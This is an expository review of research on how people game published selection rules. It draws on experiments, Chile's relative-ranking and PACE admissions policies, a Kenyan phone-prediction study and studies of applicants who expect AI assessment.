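In their experiment, three students choose between two schools in order of priority. School A has one seat, worth 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and is worth either 40 or 10 dollars to each student, with equal probability. Before choosing, a student can pay to learn which value applies to them. Students who don't pay prefer School A, while those who learn that School B is worth 40 dollars choose it and leave the seat at School A for someone else.

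Learning is worth 5 dollars to the first student in the queue and 2.50 dollars to the second, if the first also learns. If learning costs 3 dollars and students know their exact places, only the first should pay for it. If students know only whether they are in the top two, each of those two expects a benefit of 3.75 dollars, so both should pay. The three students' total payoff should then be 85.25 dollars, compared with 84.50 dollars under full disclosure and 80 dollars under no disclosure.

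The 180 participants did not behave this way. When learning cost everyone 3 dollars, total payoffs averaged 81.39 dollars under full disclosure, 80.79 under partial disclosure and 79.87 under none. The difference between full and partial disclosure in that case could be due to chance. But full disclosure did significantly better than partial disclosure in 13 of the 27 cost combinations tested, and partial disclosure never did significantly better than full.

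Artemov and Pan attribute this to mistakes. When students ahead in the queue learn, the seat at School A is more likely to be free, which gives those behind them more reason to learn too. Among participants whose best choice depended on others, 40% responded in the right direction under full disclosure, 33% under partial disclosure and 19% under none. Participants still made mistakes when the researchers told them their chance of getting the seat. Working out the best response to several sets of weights is probably harder than this task, so real applicants may handle ambiguous rules worse than simulated applicants do.

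### Drawing the rule at random

A randomised rule can discourage gaming without hiding anything. In the version that Geary and Gouk study, the institution publishes several rules and their probabilities, then randomly draws one for each applicant. The best randomised rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed one, because a fixed rule is a randomised rule with only one possible result.

Suppose a college tosses a coin between a rule based on the test and a rule based on grades, and a place is worth 1 to an applicant who would fail both. The coin toss can affect gaming in three ways:

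- **Deterrence.** If passing either rule costs 0.7, gaming would be worthwhile under a single known rule. Under the coin toss, 0.7 buys only a 50% chance, worth 0.5, so the applicant does nothing.
- **Dilution.** If passing either rule costs 0.4 but passing both costs 1, the applicant prepares for one and gets in half the time.
- **Settling.** An applicant who already passes one rule has a 50% chance and won't pay 0.7 to raise it to 100%.

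All three also affect qualified applicants who fail at least one rule, so randomising helps only if it discourages mostly unqualified people. On three datasets, choosing between two decision trees with equal probability raised accuracy by up to 8, 13 and 15 percentage points over the best single tree. These gains appeared only when gaming was moderately difficult, so that people could game one tree but not both. Adding more trees brought little further benefit.

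A randomised rule, unlike a secret one, keeps its advantage when applicants pool their results, because past draws don't reveal the next one. But two people with identical records can get different decisions, and Geary and Gouk note that applicants may need proof that the draws are random.

### Who gains from clearer information

In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025) ask how transparency affects two groups when one can change its covariates more easily than the other. Applicants see each of the rule's weights with a random error of standard deviation σ, so a smaller σ means more transparency. *Naive* applicants treat the weights they see as the true ones. *Bayesian* applicants combine them with a prior belief, relying more on the prior when σ is large.

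The table shows the average benefit of responding, which is the rise in score minus the cost of effort. The values come from applying the paper's formulas to its example, in which the true weights are 1 and 0.5. The Bayesian applicants' prior is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight.

| Error in the signal (σ) | Naive, low-cost group | Naive, high-cost group | Bayesian, low-cost group | Bayesian, high-cost group |
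|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full disclosure) | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.38 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| No usable signal | Unlimited loss | Unlimited loss | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Among naive applicants, the two groups benefit equally at one level of noise, σ. From there, more transparency widens the gap in benefit until σ reaches zero. At higher levels of noise, the low-cost group does worse than the other group, because its members find effort easier and put more of it into the wrong things. The low-cost group's average rise in score is 0.42 higher than the other group's at every level of noise.

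If Bayesian applicants are unsure enough of their prior, the gap in benefit between groups is smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. In both cases, the gap narrows because both groups lose. Avasarala and colleagues note that each group benefits most under full disclosure, so a college that disclosed less about its weights to narrow the gap would make both groups worse off.

The effect of disclosure on the gap in Bayesian applicants' scores depends on what they believed beforehand. If they expect weights half as large as the true ones, full disclosure doubles the gap from 0.21 to 0.42, because the low-cost group can do more with what it learns. If they expect weights twice as large, disclosure halves the gap from 0.83 to 0.42. The groups may also start with different knowledge. The paper proves that some level of noise can close the gap in scores for every possible set of weights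 only if the high-cost group already knows about the whole rule and the low-cost group doesn't.

### Explanations that mislead

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation includes what lawyers commonly call a right to explanation of automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

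An explanation can leave an applicant worse off than no explanation. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) considers institutions that describe a complicated rule through a simpler approximation. Suppose a college tells an applicant that each unit of test score adds 0.5 to the forecast, but only the first 0.2 units of improvement count. Each unit of coaching raises the test score by one unit, and buying *a* units costs ½*a*². The applicant buys 0.5 units, expecting to gain 0.25 at a cost of 0.125. The actual gain is only 0.1, which is less than the cost of the coaching.

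To rule out such harm, however much effort or money a change takes, the approximation must never overstate the gain from a change that would improve the forecast. Meeting this condition isn't enough, because the approximation could still show a gain from a change that brings none. Common explanation methods aren't designed to meet it. In a simulation with 100 people, LIME, which fits a straight line to a model's forecasts near a person's record, led 95% of them to make themselves worse off. A curve matched to the model at that record did the same to 49%.

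Vo and colleagues recommend giving each person one specific change and the forecast they would get after making it. The person can then weigh the gain against the effort and expense of the change, and refuse if it isn't worth it. This avoids harm if the institution gives the promised forecast, people know how much effort and expense the change will take, and they either follow the advice or do nothing. Someone who treats the advice as a hint and tries something else could still be harmed.

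The paper also proves that recommendations can produce any set of harmless responses that another kind of explanation can. For a method that uses only people's records, this holds only if people with the same record respond the same way to the same explanation. An institution can come closer to meeting this condition by asking people beforehand which changes they would prefer.

"Harmless" here means only that the better forecast is worth the effort, so a college could still recommend a test course that gets an applicant admitted but lowers their later grades.

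### Advice that many people follow

An applicant who follows a recommendation may still fail if the institution has refitted its rule in the meantime. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the advice causes the rule to change. A firm might tell rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Skilled programmers tend to be active there, but anyone can generate activity automatically. If enough applicants do so, activity stops predicting skill, and the refitted rule no longer rewards it.

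Advice is *performatively valid* if everyone whose new record would have passed the old rule also passes the refitted one, no matter how many of the new records come from people who followed the advice. The paper proves that, without unobserved confounding, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. The first is that people may be advised to change an effect of being qualified, like GitHub activity. The second is that the original decision or the advice may depend on such an effect.

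Advice that targets only causes can therefore still fail. In one of the paper's examples, the firm accepts applicants whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. Among people with a degree, 55% are qualified, so the firm accepts them. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, who tend to be less able to work independently, and advises them to get a degree. The degree helps, but only 18% of those who follow the advice become qualified. Once they make up 20% of the firm's data, the share of people with a degree who are qualified falls to 43%, and the firm rejects everyone with a degree.

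König and colleagues prove that advice to change only the causes of an outcome stays valid if the unobserved influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before people reapply. The advice also stays valid if those influences remain the same but enter in a sufficiently simple way, such as by being added to a linear formula.

They also simulated college admissions with a model fitted to real student records, in which changing an effect was easier than changing a cause. After the college refitted its rule, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for applicants who had received advice aimed only at changing the forecast. It didn't change for those who had received advice aimed at making them more likely to succeed at college. The causal model behind the second kind of advice leaves out unobserved confounding, so a college where family background affects both grades and later success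 would have weaker grounds for giving it.

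## What happened when admission rules were announced

Chile's most selective universities admit students through a central system that scores applicants by a formula and fills places in order of score. In 2012 the system added a component to the formula, but it did not reveal how to calculate that component until November 2013. This delay makes it possible to separate the effect of publishing the rule from the effect of using it.

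### Changing schools to gain points

The new component, the relative ranking, compares a student's grade average with those of the three previous graduating classes at the same school. A student below the earlier classes' average gets no bonus. Above it, the bonus rises with grades, up to the maximum of 850 points for anyone who beats the best earlier student. The universities wanted to help students who do well at weak schools. But only the school a student graduated from counted, and Chilean students can change schools until two months before the end of their final year.

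In an example with invented schools, a student with an average of 6.0 on Chile's 1-to-7 grading scale moves from a strong school to a weaker one. At the strong school, where earlier classes averaged 5.8 and the best student had 6.8, the student's ranking component is about 630 points. At the weaker school, where nobody had beaten 5.9, it is 850. Public universities in the system gave the component an average weight of 26%, so the move adds about 58 points to the application score. To gain as much from the entrance exam, the student would need about 127 more points on both the verbal and the mathematics sections, where the standard deviation is 110.

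In *Strategic Responses to College Admission Policies*, Concha-Arriagada (2026) used records of about 1.3 million final-year students from 2010 to 2018. For each student, she calculated the ranking component they would have received at every high school within two kilometres of their primary school, which she used as a proxy for home address. About 35% of students would have scored higher at the typical nearby school than at their own. She then measured how the gap in transfer rates between these students and the rest changed in 2014, when students first began their final year knowing the formula.

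A potential gain from transferring made students 1.2 percentage points more likely to do so, a rise of 54% over the average before publication. The whole increase came from Santiago, where it was 2.4 points, or 140%. Most of the extra transfers came near the end of the school year, and students tended to move to schools with lower thresholds and weaker results. The effect disappeared in 2015, when the system began to compare students with earlier classes at every school they had attended.

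This pattern is hard to explain by anything except gaming. The gap in transfers was also about the same in 2012 and 2013, when the component already counted, as in 2010, before it existed. This supports the assumption that nobody responds to a secret rule, at least when responding requires knowing which school to move to.

The assumption that everyone responds equally is much less accurate. In Santiago, a potential gain raised transfers by 8 points among students at public schools and by 4.5 points among those at high-performing schools, while students at weaker schools showed no clear response. The formula explains part of this difference, because strong schools have higher thresholds and their students gain more by leaving. But only students whose parents had high educational aspirations for them responded, and the formula does not include those aspirations. Those families probably valued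 a place more or understood the announcement better.

Even in Santiago, the announcement led fewer than 3 of every 100 students with a potential gain to transfer. Some of the rest had no reason to, since a higher score helps only if it lifts a student over a programme's cutoff. Others may have missed the opportunity or preferred to stay with their friends.

Students in Santiago with a potential gain became 1.4 percentage points more likely to enrol in a highly selective programme and 2.6 points less likely to graduate on time. They were no more likely to enter a university in the system, and no less likely to graduate eventually. The direction of these changes fits gaming, but transfers alone cannot explain the drop in on-time graduation. If they did, transferring would have lowered a student's chance of graduating on time by 108 percentage points, which is impossible. Either the estimate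 is too large or the announcement also affected students who did not transfer.

Because places are limited, these transfers reduced other applicants' chances of admission. Concha-Arriagada simulated admissions for students who finished school in 2014, scoring everyone once at the school where they began the year and once at the school where they ended it. The table shows how many more or fewer students each group sent to the most selective universities than it would have under the formula used before the ranking component was added.

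| Mother's education | Nobody transfers | Actual transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | +5.0% | +3.5% |
| High school | +2.2% | +1.5% |
| More than high school | −1.1% | −0.8% |

Transfers took away 1.5 of the 5 percentage points that the least advantaged group would have gained, or 30% of the policy's benefit to them. Across the whole system, transfers made practically no difference to any group's total. The result fits the earlier model of ranking with unequal responses, in which people who can respond take places from people who can't. But it may overstate the harm from publication, because the simulation removes every final-year transfer, including those that families would have made anyway.

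Transfers also distort evaluations of the policy. A student who leaves a strong school in October and graduates from a weak one makes the policy appear to help weak schools more than it does. Concha-Arriagada estimates that counting students by the school they graduated from doubles the policy's apparent effect.

### Guaranteed places and lower effort

Another Chilean policy, PACE, promised a place at a selective university to students at disadvantaged schools who finished in the top 15% of their school by grades. They had to take the entrance exam. Their score did not affect the guarantee, but they could use it to compete for ordinary places. Students also had to spend their last two years at the same school, so they could not qualify by transferring late.

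In 2015 the government identified 221 eligible schools and chose 64 of them at random to join. *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions* (Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, 2026) compared these schools with 64 randomly selected schools that did not join. The researchers followed 9,006 students from ninth grade until five years after high school, and in the final year of school they gave a survey and a short mathematics test to the students they could reach. Students learned of the policy at the start of eleventh grade, when half of the grades that would decide their rank were still to come.

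PACE raised first-year enrolment at selective universities by 3.0 percentage points, from 8.5% in the control schools. The gain went to students who were already in the top 15% before the announcement, whose enrolment rose by 16.6 points. By the fifth year the overall effect had shrunk to 1.5 points, partly because a larger intake produces more dropouts even at the same dropout rate, and partly because entrants from PACE schools dropped out more often. Among entrants who began in the top 15%, 61.4% of those from PACE schools were still enrolled or had graduated after five years, compared with 65.4% of those from control schools.

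The policy also lowered students' effort by 0.09 standard deviations and their mathematics scores by 0.10. The trial compared two published rules. Students in the control schools were responding to the rule that the entrance exam decided admission, and PACE added a second way in. The linear model allows effort to fall in such a comparison, even though publishing a rule never makes scores fall in that model. The effort gain in the bound on lost admission chances would then be negative.

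The cutoff model predicts that students will work less if they are sure of finishing in the top 15% and would otherwise have had to work for the exam, while students just below the cutoff will work harder. Tincani and colleagues did not find this pattern when they sorted students by their actual rank or ability. Effort and achievement fell across the range, and no group clearly worked harder.

The results look different when students are grouped by what they believed. In the control schools, 43% of students thought they were in the top 15%, and students overestimated their exam scores by about 0.6 standard deviations. Among students who thought they were above the cutoff but did not expect a high exam score, Tincani and colleagues found that PACE lowered effort by another 0.30 standard deviations for each additional grade point by which students believed they cleared the cutoff. Those who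 thought they were right at the cutoff may have worked harder, but that estimate could be due to chance.

So the cutoff model does fairly well once it uses where students think they rank. This mistake differs from the misread weights considered earlier, because students may have understood the rule perfectly and still not known their rank, which their schools did not tell them. A college that selects by rank has the same problem even if it publishes every weight, because applicants also need to know how they compare with everyone else.

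Better information would not necessarily restore effort. Tincani and colleagues fitted a model of students' choices to the trial and used it to simulate other policies:

- If students in both groups had accurate beliefs, PACE would not have lowered effort. But both groups would have worked less to begin with, and PACE would have raised enrolment by less.
- If only PACE students learned their true chances of getting in and finishing, they would work even less than they did under PACE alone.
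- If PACE students learned only that schoolwork helps people finish university, effort would fall by less and the enrolment gains would remain.

The last option looks best, but it means telling students only the fact that makes them work and leaving their other false beliefs uncorrected. A college that values honesty with applicants might be uncomfortable with that. The evidence for this option also comes from the model, not from a trial.

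PACE places were additional to the ordinary ones and stayed empty if students turned them down, so nobody lost an ordinary place to a PACE student. The trial is therefore good evidence about effort, but it can't show how many applicants would lose out if a college reserved existing places instead.

### Publishing a rule in Kenya

The Chilean studies don't measure how much accuracy an institution loses by publishing its rule. The phone experiment in Kenya does. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Digital lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what the app guessed about them. The experiment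 had three kinds of week:

1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which revealed their baseline behaviour.
2. In other weeks, participants gained or lost a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. This revealed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had, for instance, a high income. Some saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

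The analysis assumes that changing a behaviour by x units costs a person ½cx² cents, so someone paid β cents per unit changes it by β/c units. This is the linear model's response, with 1/c replacing an entry of γEEᵀ. The table shows the responses implied by some of the estimated costs.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost, c | Extra units per week if each pays 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
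| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.17 |

People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the reward, as the linear model assumes, but they reacted less to penalties. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to change behaviour found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences were roughly proportional, so behaviours that were hard to change tended to be hard for everyone.

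Differences of this kind weaken the bound only modestly. In the running example, if γ is 1/3 for half the applicants and 2/3 for the other half, instead of 0.5 for all, the largest share who can lose more than 10 points of admission chance rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. The transfers in Chile suggest that the bound could weaken more, because some groups there responded strongly and others hardly at all.

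Björkegren and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the formula. The standard rule uses the behaviours that best predict a characteristic in the control weeks. The robust rule uses those that should predict it best after people respond to the rule. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for every text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.11 cents and put some of the weight on evening texts, which are harder to change. The next table shows the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, across all the characteristics tested.

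| Rule | Error when secret | Error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead would result in an error only 9.3% higher than that of a secret standard rule. The difference between the two published rules is statistically significant across all characteristics together, but for income alone it could easily be due to chance. Neither rule predicted well, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

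These results support the usual argument for secrecy, because publishing the formula reduced accuracy. They also show that an institution can avoid more than half of that loss by planning for people's responses. The estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction 75% of the time when people saw the formula and 39% of the time when they didn't. The study's conditions favoured secrecy, because applicants to a real lender have more time and more reason to work out a hidden rule.

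Few colleges could run such an experiment before choosing their weights. A cheaper method is to ask people how they think others would respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried this with 171 people and simulated rules based on their guesses, reporting the results in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. The guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that rules based on the experiment did for income, but none of it for intelligence. People in focus groups also struggled with decimals, so the researchers rounded the weights they showed to participants. A college with a weight of 0.0015 per test point would have to do something similar.

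The experiment lacked two features of college admissions. Participants did not compete for a fixed number of payments, so one person's gain did not reduce anyone else's payment. They could also respond only by gaming the rule, because sending fewer texts for a week does not make anyone richer.

People can also respond by misreporting, which may take no effort. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), cites a study from Indonesia. After a census there began to ask about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule that decided who was eligible for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The model of an applicant weighing effort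 against reward doesn't describe such cases well, including that of the New York teachers who raised exam marks, because someone other than the applicant may control the covariates.

### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

Applicants can respond to an announcement that reveals no weights. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) tested how people respond when they learn only that an AI will assess them.

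In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college. They read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task, then described the approach they would take. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a person. They also believed much more strongly that their assessor cared about analytical traits, and this belief statistically accounted for part of the difference. In another study, people who faced an AI and a human at different times changed their self-descriptions to match the assessor.

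Real job applicants also rated themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them. Goergen and colleagues posted two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers. They told some of the 278 applicants that an AI would assess them and the others that a human would. On a scale where 7 meant strongly analytical, those expecting an AI rated themselves 4.41 on average, and those expecting a human 4.02. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled studies, but the result agrees with theirs.

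This is compatible with the evidence from Chile, where a secret formula produced no visible transfers. Chilean students had no way of knowing which school would raise their score, and changing schools is a serious step. But most people have some idea of what kind of answer an AI might score highly, and describing yourself as analytical takes little effort. A college that keeps its weights secret but announces that it uses AI should therefore expect applicants to change what they say about themselves, whether or not they guess correctly.

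In a representative sample of 1,166 Americans, the effect was stronger among younger participants, and the researchers could detect it only in those under about 62. An employer that ranked applicants by such answers could therefore favour one age group without intending to.

Applicants can also use AI to produce the record itself. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model young researchers who either study their field in depth or use AI to write more papers with little understanding. Recruiters see each applicant's number of papers and interview result. Applicants who understand the field always pass the interview, while those who don't fail with probability τ.

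When papers alone are enough to make someone worth hiring, the only stable outcome in the basic model is that nobody with a choice studies in depth, and recruiters hire everyone with many papers. Otherwise several outcomes can be stable. In one of them, recruiters hire applicants who have many papers and pass the interview, and the strongest applicants study in depth because the interview would often expose them if they didn't. This requires

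τW ≥ δ,

where W is the value of the job and δ is the extra cost to them of studying in depth. If a job is worth 10 and in-depth study costs 3, the interview has to catch at least 30% of those who lack understanding. But there is also a stable outcome in which nobody studies in depth, a passed interview tells recruiters nothing, and they hire no one.

Pal and Park have no data on real applicants, so their model can't show which outcome is likely. It does extend the earlier account of gaming. A long list of papers used to be hard to produce without understanding the field, but AI can let applicants produce one without that understanding, even if recruiters never change their rule.

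### Individual changes in admission chance

These studies report averages, for everyone or for broad groups. None measures how much each applicant's admission chance changes when a college replaces one published rule with another, which is the distribution the bound describes. Tincani and colleagues point out that even an experiment can't reveal the effect on an individual.

In the PACE trial, 11.4% of control students got into a selective university, and the policy raised this by 4.1 percentage points. The share of students who lost admission because of the policy can't be worked out from these two figures. Perhaps 4.1% of students gained admission and nobody lost it, but the figures would be the same if 6% gained it and 1.9% lost it, for instance because they studied less and did worse in the exam. The share who lost admission could be anything from zero to 11.4%, though the upper end is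 very unlikely, since every student who would have got in without PACE would then have to miss out because of it.

The quantity in the bound is slightly easier to measure because it is the *chance* of admission for a given baseline. A researcher could compare many applicants with the same baseline under each rule instead of observing one person under both. The baselines would have to come from before the announcement, and each rule would need its own pool of applicants, because in a shared pool the responses to one rule would affect admissions under the other.

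Such a trial would need around 200 applicants with similar baselines under each rule to barely distinguish a fall from about 55% to 45% from chance. Dividing test scores and grades into ten bands each gives 100 kinds of applicant, so the trial would need about 40,000 people in total, and more if it assigned rules to whole schools. A national system like Chile's has enough applicants but would have to use two different formulas in the same year.
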